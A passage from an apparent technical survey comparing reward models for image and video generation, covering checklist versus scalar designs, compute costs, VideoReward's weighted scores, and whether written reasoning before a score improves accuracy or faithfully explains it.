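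A larger saving comes from processing the clip only once. Suppose a clip takes up 2,000 tokens, the units in which a VLM processes its input, and each question takes up 20. Asking 29 questions separately means processing 58,580 tokens. If the system keeps its internal results for the clip and processes only the new question each time, the total is 2,580, which is 28% more than for a single question. Kao and colleagues estimate about 20 times the computation of one pass, so their figure doesn't seem to include this saving.

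Other designs avoid separate calls. Ban and colleagues put all the questions about an image into one call, MJ-Video computes its 28 criterion scores in a single pass, and RewardVerse does the same with all its criteria for a clip. Using criteria doesn't have to require so much computation, because most of it comes from asking questions one at a time.

A checklist reward model can take less compute to build than a scalar one. Kao and colleagues estimate that training a scalar reward model on a VLM takes 8 to 64 graphics processors and hours to days, while AutoRubric-T2I needs four processors for a few hours. That makes it attractive for ranking a few thousand images, but in long training runs, the compute needed for each score matters more.

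### Control without a checklist

A reward model trained end to end can still give separate scores for different qualities. VideoReward gives three. Liu and colleagues designed it to compute the visual and motion quality scores before it processes the prompt, so that the same clip wouldn't get different visual scores when paired with different prompts.

Users can put their own weights on the three scores without retraining the generator. For this, Liu and colleagues trained a smaller reward model that can score unfinished, noisy clips. At each step of generation, it pushes the clip toward a higher weighted score. The table shows how often the result beat the ordinary generator's clip on each quality:

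| Weights (visual, motion, prompt) | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 60.6% | 46.5% | 70.4% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 66.5% | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 86.4% | 93.2% | 26.7% |

The weights clearly change the videos, and the last row shows how much worse prompt matching gets when it has no weight. However, VideoReward picked the winning clips, so people might see a smaller difference. Three scores also give much less detail than a checklist, since a low prompt-matching score doesn't show what is wrong.

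### Written reasons before a score

Another alternative is to have the model write an explanation before it gives a score, as VideoScore2, released in September 2025, does for video. In Tang and colleagues' EvalVerse test, its scores agreed with human judgments slightly better than those of VisionReward and VideoReward on both measures. On VideoGen-RewardBench, with ties left out, its accuracy on visual quality was 63.0%, between VisionReward (59.0%) and VideoReward (75.6%). Its accuracy on matching the prompt was 49.7%, no better than guessing.

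The image model UnifiedReward allows a closer comparison, because versions with and without written reasoning share the base model Qwen3.5-9B. *RubricRM* reports higher accuracy for the version with reasoning, at 65.5% versus 57.9% on MMRB2 and 72.8% versus 69.2% on GenAI-Bench. Differences in training may explain part of the gap. In SG-PVR's tests, free-form reasoning about the clip alone helped with timing but made the alignment scores less accurate.

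Even when written reasoning improves accuracy, it is weaker evidence of how the score came about than a weighted sum is. In a weighted sum, the same answers always give the same score, and changing one answer changes the score by exactly that question's weight. A written rationale doesn't determine the score in this way. It may cite a blurry background when the low score is mainly due to a strange face it never mentions. Two clips with the same rationale can also get different scores.

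A researcher can test how much a model's score tends to depend on its written reasons by removing or reversing a reason and having the model score the clip again. This test doesn't give the user a rule for recomputing the score. *Think, then Score* (2026), another video reward model, separates reasoning from scoring, which could make such tests easier.

However, the sum guarantees only the last step and doesn't show why the judge answered "no" to a question about physics. A written reason might describe a cup passing through a table, which the user can check in the clip. RubricRM combines the two approaches by writing an analysis for each criterion and then adding up the weighted scores, so a user gets a description of the fault and a total that anyone can recompute.
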